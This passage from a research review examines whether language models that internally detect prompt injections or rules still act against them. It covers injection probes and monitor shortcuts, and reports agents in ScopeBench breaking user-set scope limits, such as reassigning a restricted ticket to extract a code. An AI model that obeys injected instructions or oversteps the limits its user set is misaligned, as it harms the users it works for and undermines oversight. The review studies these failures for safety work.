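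In the three models that followed injections least often, the best match concerned the model's own next step, such as a risk that injected instructions were influencing its planned response. Dong and colleagues suggest that exposure affects behaviour more when a model connects that exposure to its plans. This is plausible, but eight models is a small sample. Qwen3.5-2B, the smallest model, followed injections in only 3.0% of runs, close to Gemma-4-31B's 2.8%, even though its best match had nothing to do with plans. It may have been too weak to carry out the injected tasks.

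A probe can also score highly because of much cruder differences. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, replayed recorded web-browsing tasks to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads screenshots, and inserted injections. When the injection was a visible banner, their probe reached an AUROC of 0.998. They then drew gibberish banners with the same size, position, font and colour. On 20 test tasks, they could not rule out that the probe was no better than chance at telling the real banners from the gibberish ones.

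They also inserted injections as text. A classifier given only four numbers, including the prompt's length, separated clean prompts from injected ones perfectly, while the probes reached only 0.705 and 0.771. The comparison is a little unfair because one of the four numbers was the difference in length between a prompt and its clean copy, which is always zero for clean prompts and positive for injected ones. No monitor in real use would have this number, and the probes clearly did not make full use of it. Still, the result shows that a detector could have solved this test without any information about what the text meant.

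Dong and colleagues address this worry by adding training examples, which narrowed the gap between the probe's results on familiar and unfamiliar combinations. The Qwen3-8B probe also reached 0.965 on material from two other benchmarks. These results make it less likely that the probe relies on simple shortcuts such as length, but they do not establish whether it can tell a foreign instruction from a legitimate one.

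Two further results suggest that the signal reflects the text more than the agent. When Qwen3-8B read other agents' transcripts, with no decision to make, its probe detected the injections about as well as the acting agents' own probes did. Probes on two base models, which had not been trained to act as assistants, also detected the injections, scoring 0.964 and 0.945. This fits Bigoulaeva and colleagues' finding that base models encode instructions without using them to select how they process a query.

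### Recognition in the model's own words

To see what happened after exposure, Dong and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read Qwen3-8B's reasoning and tool call in 634 turns. Each contained an injection that the probe had flagged, and all came from banking and travel settings in which attacks were especially likely to succeed. In 298 turns (47.0%), Qwen3-8B recognised the risk in its reasoning but did not defend against it. In 196 (30.9%), its reasoning never discussed the risk, including 26 turns with no reasoning at all. In the remaining 140 (22.1%), it recognised the risk and acted safely.

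The 298 turns are the closest match to "it knew and did it anyway", but the model did not follow the injected instruction in every one. The category includes any turn in which the model recognised the risk but did not successfully defend against it, even if its tool call did nothing to advance the injected goal.

Other figures from the same audit give a lower bound on how often the model recognised the risk in a run where it also carried out the injected task. As a predictor that the attack would eventually fail, the 140 safe turns had a precision of 92.9% and a recall of 47.8%. If Dong and colleagues counted by turn, which fits the percentages, 130 of the safe turns came from runs in which the attack failed, and those runs contained 272 turns in total. The model did not defend itself in the other 142. Even if all 142 were among the 298 turns in which it recognised the risk but did not defend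 itself, the remaining 156 came from runs in which the attack succeeded. Those 156 are about a quarter of the 634 turns, which is the minimum, though the model may have recognised the risk and carried out the task at different turns.

In a separate test, the researchers searched for injections that succeeded against the agent and kept only those. The existing probes still detected them, with an AUROC of 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B.

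A model's written recognition that an instruction is out of bounds is stronger evidence of knowledge than a probe score. To write "this tool result contains a suspicious request", the model must have used some information about the request, whereas a probe may rely on a direction that no later layer uses. The sentence also states what the model recognised, while the meaning of a probe's score depends on the cases used to train it. The sentence then becomes part of the text that the model processes before it produces the tool call, so the information is available when the model acts.

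Written recognition doesn't prove that the model knew the instruction was out of bounds, because it may have picked up a habit of mentioning injection risks around tool results. A single judge model also decided what counted as recognition. A model that doesn't mention the risk may still have recognised it, but in the 196 turns without any discussion of the risk, the probe is the only evidence that it did.

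Dong and colleagues then tested what happens when the sentence is always there. Whenever the probe's score crossed a threshold, they began the model's reasoning with a short passage saying that it had just seen untrusted content and must not carry out tasks from it. On eight hard combinations, the success rate of injections against Qwen3-8B fell from 47.2% to 2.9%. Inserting the passage at every turn gave a similar rate of 3.6%, but the agent then completed only 54.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 69.1% when the passage was inserted only above the threshold. So the probe's main benefit was avoiding insertions on harmless turns. Because the passage also included an instruction, the experiment doesn't show that recognition alone would have been enough.

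In 108 of 4,260 runs testing the passage at several thresholds, the attack succeeded even though the model's reasoning had begun with the passage. In one of these runs, the user wanted a French restaurant in Paris that was open on Sundays. The model restated the task, compared the restaurants and chose one, but in its next tool call it sent an email that the user had not asked for.

### Which signals go with successful injections?

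If the presence of an injection and the model's following it are different events, a probe for one should be a poor probe for the other. On Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues' exposure probes reached an AUROC of 0.959 to 0.976 across their sets of new data, while probes trained to predict whether the attack would eventually succeed reached 0.825 to 0.891. Even the lower range probably overstates how well the probes predict success, because the test data included turns without any injection. An injection can't succeed unless it is present, so part of a success probe's score comes from detecting presence.

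In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026), of the security company Operant AI, compared five readouts on two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They gave each model 2,000 prompts containing injections and used a judge model to classify whether each response followed the injection. Qwen followed the injection in 800 cases and Gemma in 569.

One of the readouts, PIShield, is a linear probe trained to tell injected prompts from clean ones, and another is a probe trained on output from the Jacobian lens. A third, Attention Tracker, uses attention, the mechanism by which a layer passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far. Attention Tracker measures how far certain heads shift their weight away from the user's instruction. A fourth, based on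 a theory called role confusion, measures whether the outside text produces activations like those of a privileged instruction. The fifth is Dong and colleagues' exposure probe.

Gupta and Tembey scored failed and successful injections separately, each against the same 1,000 harmless prompts. These are the AUROCs:

| Readout | Qwen, failed | Qwen, successful | Gemma, failed | Gemma, successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
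| PIShield | 0.898 | 0.637 | 0.980 | 0.821 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.850 | 0.753 | 0.788 | 0.519 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.691 | 0.949 | 0.636 | 0.887 |
| Role confusion | 0.631 | 0.822 | 0.757 | 0.802 |
| Exposure probe | 0.812 | 0.873 | 0.615 | 0.855 |

On both models, PIShield and the Jacobian lens detect failed injections better than successful ones, while the other three do the reverse. Gupta and Tembey suggest that the first pattern reflects the model recognising an injection, and the second reflects the injection influencing the model. A blatant injection is easy to recognise and therefore to reject, while a subtle one may produce only a weak recognition signal and still influence the response. If this is right, a strong recognition signal suggests, if anything, that the model will keep to its task.

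The figures compare successful and failed injections only with harmless prompts, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a detector predicts which injections succeed. Suppose every harmless prompt scores 0.5 on some detector. Of the successful injections, 95% score 0.6 and the rest 0.1. Of the failed ones, 69% score 0.9 and the rest 0.1. Against harmless prompts, the AUROC is 0.95 for successful injections and 0.69 for failed ones, almost exactly what Attention Tracker achieved on Qwen. Yet most failed injections score higher than any successful one, so the detector's AUROC for predicting which injections succeed is only 0.30. Swapping the 0.6 and 0.9 scores would raise it to 0.96 without changing either comparison with harmless prompts.

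The average scores make the bad case unlikely here. On Qwen, Attention Tracker's average score was 0.808 for successful injections and 0.475 for failed ones, while PIShield's was 0.594 for successful injections and 0.856 for failed ones. But to get more successes, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed injections with strengthened versions that worked, and these make up 234 of the 569 successful injections on Gemma. A readout might therefore respond to the text added to strengthen an injection instead of to the injection's influence on the model.

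The exposure probe is also hard to fit into their explanation. It and PIShield are both linear probes that read the residual stream at the end of the prompt and are trained on labels for whether an injection is present, yet they show opposite patterns. The training data, or details of how Gupta and Tembey adapted each method, may therefore matter as much as the distinction between recognition and influence.

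The missing comparison, between injections that succeed and injections that fail, is the subject of work by Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*. For each attention head, they compute the share of attention that goes to the developer's instruction instead of the outside data:

$$\rho = \frac{S_{\text{ins}}}{S_{\text{ins}} + S_{\text{data}} + \epsilon}$$

$S_{\text{ins}}$ and $S_{\text{data}}$ are the weights that the last token of the prompt gives to the instruction and the data, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A head that gives 0.3 of its weight to the instruction, 0.1 to the data and the rest to formatting tokens has a $\rho$ of 0.75. Qin and colleagues train two probes on these numbers, one to detect whether an injection is present and the other to predict whether the model will follow it.

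Gupta and Tembey report that the presence probe detected injections perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000 across six models, but reached only 0.707 when used to predict which injections the models would follow. A probe trained to predict following averaged 0.953. This is good evidence that the attention pattern carries information about both events and that a detector of one is a mediocre detector of the other. However, the 0.953 may partly reflect the experimental design. Qin and colleagues varied the developer's instructions over six levels, and models resist injections better under some instructions than others. A probe that only identified the level could therefore beat chance without any information about the particular injection.

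An earlier experiment by Ye and colleagues, which Gupta and Tembey cite, also compared injections with one another, measuring how closely each injected passage resembled a user message in the model's activations. The attack succeeded in 2% of cases in the group with the lowest resemblance and 70% in the group with the highest. If a model represents a planted instruction as coming from its user, it follows the instruction by mistake, which is nearly the opposite of knowing that the instruction is out of bounds.

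### Constraints that models encode but do not use

The knowledge-action gap can also appear when nobody is trying to manipulate the model. In a well-known puzzle, a user asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Most leading models answered "walk", overlooking that the car has to be there.

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) presents 100 everyday scenarios of this kind, each with a tempting cue (the short distance) and an unstated requirement (the car). Each scenario has a second version in which the requirement no longer applies. Like an authorized twin, this second version shows whether a model responds to the requirement or always gives the same kind of answer.

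Of the 14 models, seven applied the requirement too readily, two applied it too rarely, and five were roughly balanced. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the seven, was right in 88.6% of trials when the requirement applied but in only 60.4% when it did not. The two that applied it too rarely were GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, and the larger one was right in 68.6% of trials when the requirement applied and 87.2% when it did not. Testing only the original scenarios would have overstated Opus 4.6's understanding, since part of its success came from caution that did not depend on the facts.

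Li and colleagues used a probe on model activations to tell whether a prompt was the original or the altered version. The probe was 94.5% accurate on Qwen3-14B and 88.0% accurate on GPT-OSS-20B. But higher probe scores correlated only weakly with a stronger preference for the right answer, with rank correlations of 0.125 and 0.224 respectively.

They then wrote a third version of each scenario that stated the requirement outright, and copied the activation at its last token into a run on the original. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the log of the ratio between the right answer's probability and the tempting answer's by 6.38 on average, which multiplies the ratio by about 590. Copying the same activation into the version without the requirement lowered the log ratio by only 0.84. In GPT-OSS-20B, the intervention changed the log ratio on the original scenarios by only −0.07.

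Li and colleagues conclude that the failure lies in routing, meaning that the information is present in the model but does not reach the decision. GPT-OSS-20B fits this description, since a probe can decode the information but it seems to have no effect on the answer. But the evidence has gaps. The researchers trained the probes on pairs of prompts with different wording, so the probes may have detected the edit instead of the requirement. They also changed only one token at one layer, and the information might affect the answer somewhere else. Qwen3-14B is one of the balanced models, so the study offers no such test on any model that applies requirements too readily.

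When Li and colleagues asked models to reason step by step or list preconditions first, the models mentioned the hidden requirement in 84% to 96% of answers. Accuracy on the original scenarios rose by only one to four percentage points on average, and the models became much more likely to apply the requirement where it did not apply. A model can write down a constraint without working out whether it is relevant. In the support-ticket task, an agent that writes "I must not change permissions without approval" shows that it encodes the rule, but it would have to write something like "the user has not approved this change" to show that it has classed the request as forbidden.

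### Agents that know the boundary from the start

An agent can also break a rule set by its own user. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in security testing, where clients specify which systems an agent may touch. In one of its 30 tasks, the agent has an ordinary helpdesk account and must check whether the account can read a code in a restricted ticket. The user tells the agent not to change who owns any ticket, but the code becomes readable only after the agent assigns the ticket to itself. An agent that delivers the code has therefore broken the rule, and an honest agent that obeys the rule has to report that it could not get the code. The other tasks also cannot be completed without breaking the user's rules.

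Eight models made 1,440 attempts under such rules. An automatic check of the deliverable proved violations in 227 of them. This check misses agents that broke a rule without handing in a result, so Caldwell and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 review the remaining runs, and it flagged 331 more. Together that is 39% of all runs. A human expert reviewed a sample and confirmed violations in 36 of the 50 flagged runs, and found none that Sonnet had missed. At that rate about 240 of the 331 would be real, and the total would be closer to a third. 46 of the 331 are almost certainly real, because the secret code appears in the agent's tool output.

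These rates come from tasks with no permitted way to reach the goal, so they probably overstate how often agents would break restrictions in ordinary work. They also differ widely between models of similar ability. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 81.1% of attempts without restrictions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 71.1%, but with restrictions, Opus stayed within its limits in 70.0% of runs and Sonnet in 34.4%. The model that stayed within its limits most often, at 86.7%, completed only 12.2% of attempts without restrictions, so it may have complied partly because it was unable to do the tasks.

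All of these agents had the boundary in their instructions before they acted, so their violations were informed in the sense that Fayyazi and colleagues use. But an agent can read a rule without classing a particular tool call as a breach of it, and Caldwell and colleagues did not record activations, which might have shown whether the agents did so. In some runs, the agent went out of scope to obtain the code and seems to have recognised this only afterwards. It then withheld the code and looked for a permitted way to get it until it ran out of turns. These runs therefore don't show that the agent knew it was breaking the rule when it acted.

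## Predicting compliance with an instruction before the answer is written

Agents can break a rule at any of many steps, which makes their violations hard to predict. It is simpler to predict whether a single answer will follow an explicit instruction. Suppose a user asks for a product description of at most 50 words that doesn't contain the word "cheap". A short program can check both requirements. Researchers can save the activations at the end of the prompt, let the model write the description, and train a probe to predict from the activations whether the description will pass both checks.

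### Two failures with the same label

Suppose the description comes out at 63 words when the limit was 50. The model may have been unable to keep to the limit, perhaps because it doesn't track the length of its text accurately enough, or it may have been able to write a shorter description and still didn't. The program records a failure in both cases, but the model disregarded the instruction only in the second.

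One failed answer can't distinguish inability from non-compliance, but repeated attempts can help. Let $\pi$ stand for the way the model generates answers, including its sampling settings and how long it reasons. Its success rate on a prompt $x$ is

$$s(\pi, x) = \Pr[\text{an answer that } \pi \text{ generates from } x \text{ satisfies the instruction}]$$

Researchers estimate whether a model can follow an instruction by sampling several answers and counting how many comply. If 20% of answers comply, the chance that at least one of ten does is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%, so a model that can comply will often do so within a few attempts. If the success rate stays near zero however the prompt is worded and however long the model reasons, the model more likely lacks the ability. The boundary between being unable to comply and being able to but failing is not sharp, since a model that complies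 once in a thousand attempts can comply only in a weak sense.

A success probe is trained on pass and fail labels, which don't distinguish instructions the model couldn't satisfy from those it could have satisfied but disregarded. The probe can therefore reach a high AUROC by recognising requests that are hard for the model, even if it can't predict when the model will disregard an instruction. It would still be useful to someone who needs 50-word descriptions, but of little use in the support-ticket task, because leaving an account's permissions alone takes no skill.

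### Five instructions and a hundred tasks

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, ran an early direct test on four small chat models from 2023 and 2024. They chose five types of instruction from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The five types were to include certain keywords, avoid certain keywords, use a word a minimum number of times, include placeholders in square brackets, and end with an exact phrase. They combined each type with the same 100 tasks, such as writing a résumé or a joke about programmers.

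In the original benchmark, each type of instruction has its own set of about 20 tasks, so a probe might learn to recognise those tasks. This design pairs every task with every type of instruction, so the subject of the text helps the probe much less.

Heo and colleagues read the activations at the end of the prompt, halfway through the answer and at the end of the answer. They trained linear probes on 70% of the tasks and tested them on the rest. At the end of the prompt, the AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.88, about as high as at the end of the answer (0.72 to 0.86). Halfway through, it was 0.54 to 0.58. They conclude that models may represent internally whether they will follow an instruction before they start to write.

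But the models' success depended heavily on the type of instruction. LLaMA-2-7B satisfied 86% of the instructions to repeat a word, 79% of those to include keywords and 76% of those to add placeholders, but only 24% of those to end with a phrase and 19% of those to avoid keywords. A detector could exploit this by recognising the type of instruction and nothing else. If it gives every prompt its type's success rate $p_i$ as a score, and the types are equally common, its AUROC is

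$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} p_i\,(1-p_j)\,c_{ij}}{\sum_i p_i \,\sum_j (1-p_j)}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is 1 if $p_i > p_j$, one half if they are equal, and 0 otherwise. For LLaMA-2-7B this comes to 0.81, which is higher than the probe's 0.77. The same calculation for the other models gives the third column below. The other columns are the AUROCs that Heo and colleagues report for the end of the prompt.

| Model | Probe, new tasks | Type of instruction alone (calculated) | Probe, new types |
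|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

The calculation assumes that Heo and colleagues pooled the five types when they computed the AUROC, as their description of the test suggests. If they did, the results on new tasks are no evidence that the probes detect anything beyond the type of instruction. The dip halfway through the answer would also be consistent with probes that detect only the type, since the activations probably contain less information about the instruction once the model is in the middle of a résumé. A better test would train and score a probe within one type, much as Fayyazi and colleagues compare scores only within the same task template.

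The last column shows that probes trained on four instruction types did little better than guessing on the fifth. Training on more types didn't help. With 23 types in eight categories, the averages for the four models ranged from 0.44 to 0.57. Scores for single categories ranged from 0.12 to 0.94, but some rest on very few cases. The 0.12, for instance, comes from instructions about which language to answer in, and LLaMA-2-13B followed only 10% of them. Heo and colleagues conclude that there may be no general direction for following instructions. This matters for the support agent because a developer can't collect labelled violations of every rule in advance.

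It is also unclear how many of the failures reflect inability. The forbidden keywords were often central to the task, such as "resume", "software" and "engineer" in a résumé for a software engineer. A model can write sentences without these words, but it has to keep avoiding the most natural choice. Inability is an unlikely explanation for the failures to end with an exact phrase. LLaMA-2-7B followed that instruction in only 24% of cases, yet in the larger set it followed 98% of the instructions about how an answer should start or end, although the instructions in the two sets differ.

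### Steering, and what the direction tracks

To test whether their direction affects behaviour, Heo and colleagues used steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha D$$

Here $D$ is the probe's weight vector and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. Steering raised success rates from 57% to 59% for LLaMA-2-7B, from 61% to 65% for LLaMA-2-13B, from 58% to 64% for Mistral-7B and from 71% to 74% for Phi-3-mini. Steering along random directions lowered the rates by two to eight points. In one example, the model was told to include three keywords in a résumé, and it used one without steering and all three with it.

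These gains are small, and the researchers trained the direction on the same prompts they used to test it, though they say results on held-out prompts were similar but slightly worse. Steering in the opposite direction should make models fail more often, but it lowered success only two or three points more than steering in random directions did. The researchers also applied the change at the last layer, where the only remaining step is choosing the next token. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can influence word choice, but it is far from showing that the model uses an internal prediction of its own compliance.

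They then tried to find out what the direction represents. They changed 20 prompts with forbidden keywords in three ways: switching to a more familiar task, making the instruction easier, or rewording the prompt without changing its meaning. For each change, they averaged the activations over five altered versions, subtracted the activation for the original, and measured how closely the difference aligned with $D$. They show results only for the two LLaMA models, where rewording aligned with $D$ more than the other changes did.

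Heo and colleagues take this to mean that models fail at simple, clear instructions because small changes in wording change how the model encodes the prompt. That would be evidence that the models are able to follow the instructions, since a reworded request is no harder to satisfy. But this test only measured activations, not whether the reworded prompts led to more or fewer violations.

### Rewording the same request

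In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how changing a prompt affects whether models follow its instruction. They gave 46 models the 541 IFEval prompts and nine variations of each. Three variations rephrased the prompt, three added a compatible requirement, and three changed the task or a detail of the instruction, such as the number of words. A model passes a case only if it follows the instruction in all ten versions of the prompt.

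GPT-5 satisfied 95.9% of the original prompts but passed all ten prompts in only 78.4% of cases. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, scored 58.0% and 22.2%. A drop like this could occur even if wording didn't matter, because a model with an independent 95.9% chance on each prompt would pass all ten in only about 66% of cases. GPT-5 did better than that, which suggests that its failures cluster, with some requests failing in many versions and others in none.

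The variations that only rephrase the prompt are better evidence. GPT-5 satisfied the original and all three rephrasings in 90.4% of cases. In another 5.5%, it satisfied the original but failed at least one rephrasing, compared with 16.6% for Qwen3-0.6B. By default, the models chose the top-ranked token at every step, which removes most of the randomness, so the wording is the likely cause of these failures. Inability is a poor explanation, because the model had satisfied the same requirement in the original prompt.

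Dong, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 48 writing tasks and asked for at least, at most or around a given number of words, from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Raising the limit from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many answers fail, even though any answer that meets the 600-word limit also meets the 610-word one. The model had therefore already written answers that would have passed.

Predicting this is hard for a probe at the end of the prompt, because it has to predict the outcome for one exact wording when a trivial change could reverse it. Dong, Zhang and colleagues tried predicting failures as one of three ways to make models more reliable, alongside further training and extra computation when answering. Rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers and a check discards the bad ones, worked best. It raised Qwen3-4B above LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model more than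 fifteen times its size. Rejection sampling can only select an answer the model is able to write, so many of Qwen3-4B's failures can't have been due to inability.

### Predicting a correct answer

Probes have a better record at predicting whether a model will solve a problem, which is a different question from whether it will follow an instruction. A model that gets an equation wrong has usually tried to do what the user asked, so the failures these probes learn from are almost all cases where the model was unable to do the task.

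In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from the last few tokens before the answer. On mathematics, linear probes reached AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.85, depending on the model and how its answers were scored. A classifier that used only the words in the prompt reached 0.58 to 0.72. For one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, prompt length alone did better than the linear probe, with an AUROC of 0.73 compared to 0.68.

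The study also used competition problems that had been rated by how difficult human students found them. Probes predicted this human difficulty much better than they predicted the model's own success rate. With GPT-OSS-20B at its lowest reasoning effort, the rank correlations were 0.84 for human difficulty and 0.58 for success rate. So when a probe predicts failure, it may be partly detecting that a problem looks hard to people. It must also detect something else, because it predicted which problems the model would fail better than the human ratings did.

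A linear probe was worse at predicting GPT-OSS-20B's success on mathematics when the model reasoned for longer. From low to medium to high reasoning effort, the model's success rate rose from 86.6% to 91.4% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.70 to 0.64. A non-linear probe, which can combine activations in more complicated ways than a weighted sum, scored 0.79, 0.67 and 0.76. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that at high effort the information is still present but no longer in a form that a linear probe can use.

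The evidence for this is thin. The AUROCs are averages over three sets of problems, and one of them, AIME 2025, has only 30. GPT-OSS-20B solved 93.3% of these at high effort, so it failed two. A third of the average therefore depends on how a probe ranked those two problems, which could account for much of the gap between 0.64 and 0.76. The non-linear probe was worse than the linear one at predicting the success rate on the competition problems with human ratings, and its correlation fell to 0.11 at high effort. It also did worse on programming problems at high effort, with an AUROC of 0.64 against 0.69.

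A simpler reason to expect the decline is that the saved activations come from before the first word of reasoning, so they can't reflect a mistake the model makes, or catches, a thousand words later. The more a model reasons, the more the outcome depends on steps it takes after the activations are saved. The same should apply to following an instruction if the model thinks about whether and how to satisfy it before answering.

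Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, predicted whether a model's answer would be right, both before and during its reasoning. They tested two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers so that guessing would be 50% accurate. Before the first token of the answer, their non-linear probes were 60.0% to 76.4% accurate. As a text baseline, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to make the same prediction from the prompt alone. It was 53.5% to 69.1% accurate.

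The probe was more accurate in all six comparisons, by between 1.6 and 7.3 percentage points. With 1,000 test problems, an accuracy of about 67% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smallest lead could easily be due to chance. The probe's reported accuracy may also be too high, because it comes from the best of more than 30 layers, and the researchers seem to have compared the layers on the test problems. BERT also handles mathematics poorly, and a current language model given the same problems might match the probe.

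Seeing more of the answer improved accuracy less than one might expect. For Llama-3.1-8B on olympiad problems, the probe was 76.4% accurate before the answer was written and 75.9% accurate with the full answer. Across the six combinations, accuracy with the full answer was only 69.4% to 80.2%. Some of the improvement came from the answer's wording. When Mistral-7B got a multiple-choice problem wrong, it often wrote that the options seemed to contain a mistake, and BERT's accuracy on that set rose from 60.1% to 71.8% as BERT saw more of the answer.

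### A robot and the wrong cup

Researchers can distinguish a robot's inability to do a task from non-compliance by watching what it does instead. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, studied world action models, which control a robot by jointly predicting what its cameras will see and how it should move. These models often repeat a task from their training and ignore a new instruction. On a benchmark that gives familiar scenes new goals, a model called OpenWAM completed the instructed task in 5.1% of attempts and the old task in 80.9%. The robot could evidently handle objects in these scenes but handled the wrong ones.

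To test whether the model represents the instruction at all, Ji and colleagues built scenes that pair the same camera image with different instructions, such as picking up the red cup or the green one. They divided the image into patches and trained probes to tell whether a patch belonged to the object the robot was told to pick up. A probe that ignored the instruction would score exactly 50% on average, because each object is the target under one instruction and not under the other.

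Averaged over all layers and components, the probes were 51.5% accurate on the original OpenWAM and 77.5% accurate on a version that had also trained on pairs of such instructions. The original model did carry some information about the target, but Ji and colleagues argue that a stronger signal outweighed it, one that marks the object the model had learned to handle in that scene. To isolate the part that depends on the instruction, they subtracted the activations for object B from those for object A, once under the instruction to pick A and once under the instruction to pick B. If $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ are these differences, everything that stays the same under both instructions cancels in

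$$I = \frac{\Delta_A - \Delta_B}{2}$$

Adding 32 times this vector to the activations for the instructed object raised OpenWAM's success rate on a set of picking tasks from 3.8% to 53.0%. The gripper reached the right object in 80.0% of attempts, up from 7.0%. In the attempts that account for the gap between 80.0% and 53.0%, the robot reached the right object but didn't complete the task, which is closer to inability.

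This intervention makes the signal far stronger than normal, but a monitor would have to work with the signal at its normal strength. Ji and colleagues therefore also tested whether the robot succeeds more often on instructions whose target the probes decode well. They ran 36 instructions from 15 new scenes 20 times each, both on the original OpenWAM and on a version with less of the extra training. After accounting for which model was running, an increase of one standard deviation in probe accuracy, about ten percentage points, multiplied the odds of success by 2.96. That would raise a 45% success rate to about 71%.

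The effect looks large, but the 1,440 runs provide much less evidence than 1,440 independent runs would. Instructions for the same scene share an image, and repeated runs of one instruction share its probe score, so the analysis treats each scene as a single cluster. With 15 clusters, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.03 to about 8.6 (p = 0.045), and the statistical method tends to understate uncertainty with so few clusters. Within each model, the rank correlations between probe accuracy and success were 0.32 and 0.33, and neither was statistically significant. The test also counted only completed grasps as successes, so a robot that reached for the right cup and dropped it was scored the same as one that reached for the wrong cup.

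## Whether the represented rule causes the behaviour

When Ji and colleagues amplified the signal for the instructed object, their robot reached for the right cup far more often, yet the accuracy of their probes only weakly predicted its success. A signal can therefore strongly affect behaviour and still predict it poorly. A probe can also predict what an agent will do by reading a signal that has no effect on the agent.

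### Prediction without causation, and causation without prediction

Suppose the support agent breaks its rule in 40% of long tickets and 5% of short ones, because a long ticket puts more text between the rule and the request. Angry customers write 80 of 100 long tickets but only 20 of 100 short ones. A probe that detects customer anger will then predict violations, since the agent breaks the rule in 33% of tickets from angry customers and only 12% of tickets from calm ones. But if only length affects violations, deleting the anger signal from the activations won't prevent any.

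Suppose the agent encodes "change nothing without approval" equally strongly in every run, because the rule is at the top of every prompt. A probe for this encoding gives every run the same score, so its AUROC for predicting violations is 0.5. The encoding might still be why the agent usually follows the rule. Deleting it might raise the share of runs in which the agent breaks the rule from 20% to 90%.

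With $V$ for a violation and $s$ for the strength of a signal, prediction depends on the difference

$$\Pr[V \mid s \text{ high}] - \Pr[V \mid s \text{ low}]$$

while causation depends on

$$\Pr[V \mid \text{do}(s \text{ high})] - \Pr[V \mid \text{do}(s \text{ low})]$$

where "do" means that a researcher sets the signal instead of observing it. For the customer's anger, the first difference is 21 percentage points and the second is zero. For the encoded rule, nobody can compute the first, because the signal is never low, and the second is −70 points.

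### Four tests and their controls

Let $v$ be a direction of length 1 that represents "this change is unauthorized". Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

If the agent uses this signal to hold back, it should now make more unapproved changes, and its behaviour in the authorized twin should stay the same.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run, at the same layer and token. If the represented rule causes the behaviour, patching in an activation from the authorized version of the task should make the agent go ahead with the unapproved change, and the opposite swap should make it hold back. Steering towards "unauthorized" should make the agent hold back even when it has approval, and stronger steering should have a larger effect. Researchers can also penalise a probe's score during training, such as a score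 that rises when the agent is about to do something forbidden. If the forbidden action depends on the representation the probe measures, it should become rarer as the score falls.

Any large disturbance to an agent's activations can change how often it appears to follow a rule. If the rule forbids changing permissions, an agent with scrambled activations may write nonsense that changes no permissions, and a simple count of violations would record perfect compliance. The most important control is therefore a push of equal size in a random direction. In a space with $d$ dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in magnitude with any given direction, or 0.02 if activations have 2,560 numbers. The random push therefore disturbs the activation as much as a push along $v$, the direction that represents the rule, but barely changes the activation's component along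 $v$. If both pushes change behaviour equally, the representation of the rule doesn't explain the effect.

A larger effect from changing activations along the rule's direction than along a random one can be weak evidence that the rule causes the behaviour, because later layers may respond little to changes in most directions. Activations from real but unrelated runs are a stricter control. Late patches need particular caution, because a patch after the last layer copies the model's decision, whether or not it was based on the rule.

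A failed intervention is also only weak evidence that the represented rule doesn't cause the behaviour, because the agent may hold the same information at several tokens, and later layers can restore what the researcher removed.

### Hazards that a probe finds and the model misses

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel et al., 2026) tested whether interventions could correct a model that misses medical hazards. It used 400 patient cases, 144 of which physicians had judged hazardous, for example because of a drug interaction or a severe allergic reaction. The task can reveal the same kind of gap between what a model knows and what it does, even though nothing in the task is forbidden.

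Linear probes on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982 at the best layer. The model's answers flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%). Basu and colleagues subtract the second figure from the first and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's internal representation and its output.

Subtracting the model's sensitivity of 45.1% from the probe's AUROC has no clear meaning, because the two measure different things. The AUROC is the share of pairs of a hazardous and a benign case that the probe ranks correctly, and it involves no cut-off. Sensitivity is the share of hazards the model flags at one particular cut-off, and it leaves out the benign cases. A model that flagged every patient would have a sensitivity of 100%, and the same subtraction would suggest that it acts on more information than it represents.

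A fair comparison needs the model's false alarms, which it raised in 40 of the 256 benign cases (15.6%). For a detector that only answers yes or no, the AUROC is the average of its sensitivity and the share of benign cases it passes:

$$\frac{0.451 + 0.844}{2} \approx 0.65$$

On the same scale, the probe scores 0.98 and the model's answers score 0.65. We can also work out how many hazards the probe would catch at the model's false-alarm rate of 15.6%. Each hazard it missed would rank below at least 15.6% of the benign cases, but only 1.8% of all pairs of a hazard and a benign case are in the wrong order. The probe would therefore miss at most 0.018 / 0.156, or about 12%, of the hazards and catch at least 88%, which is 43 percentage points more than the model catches.

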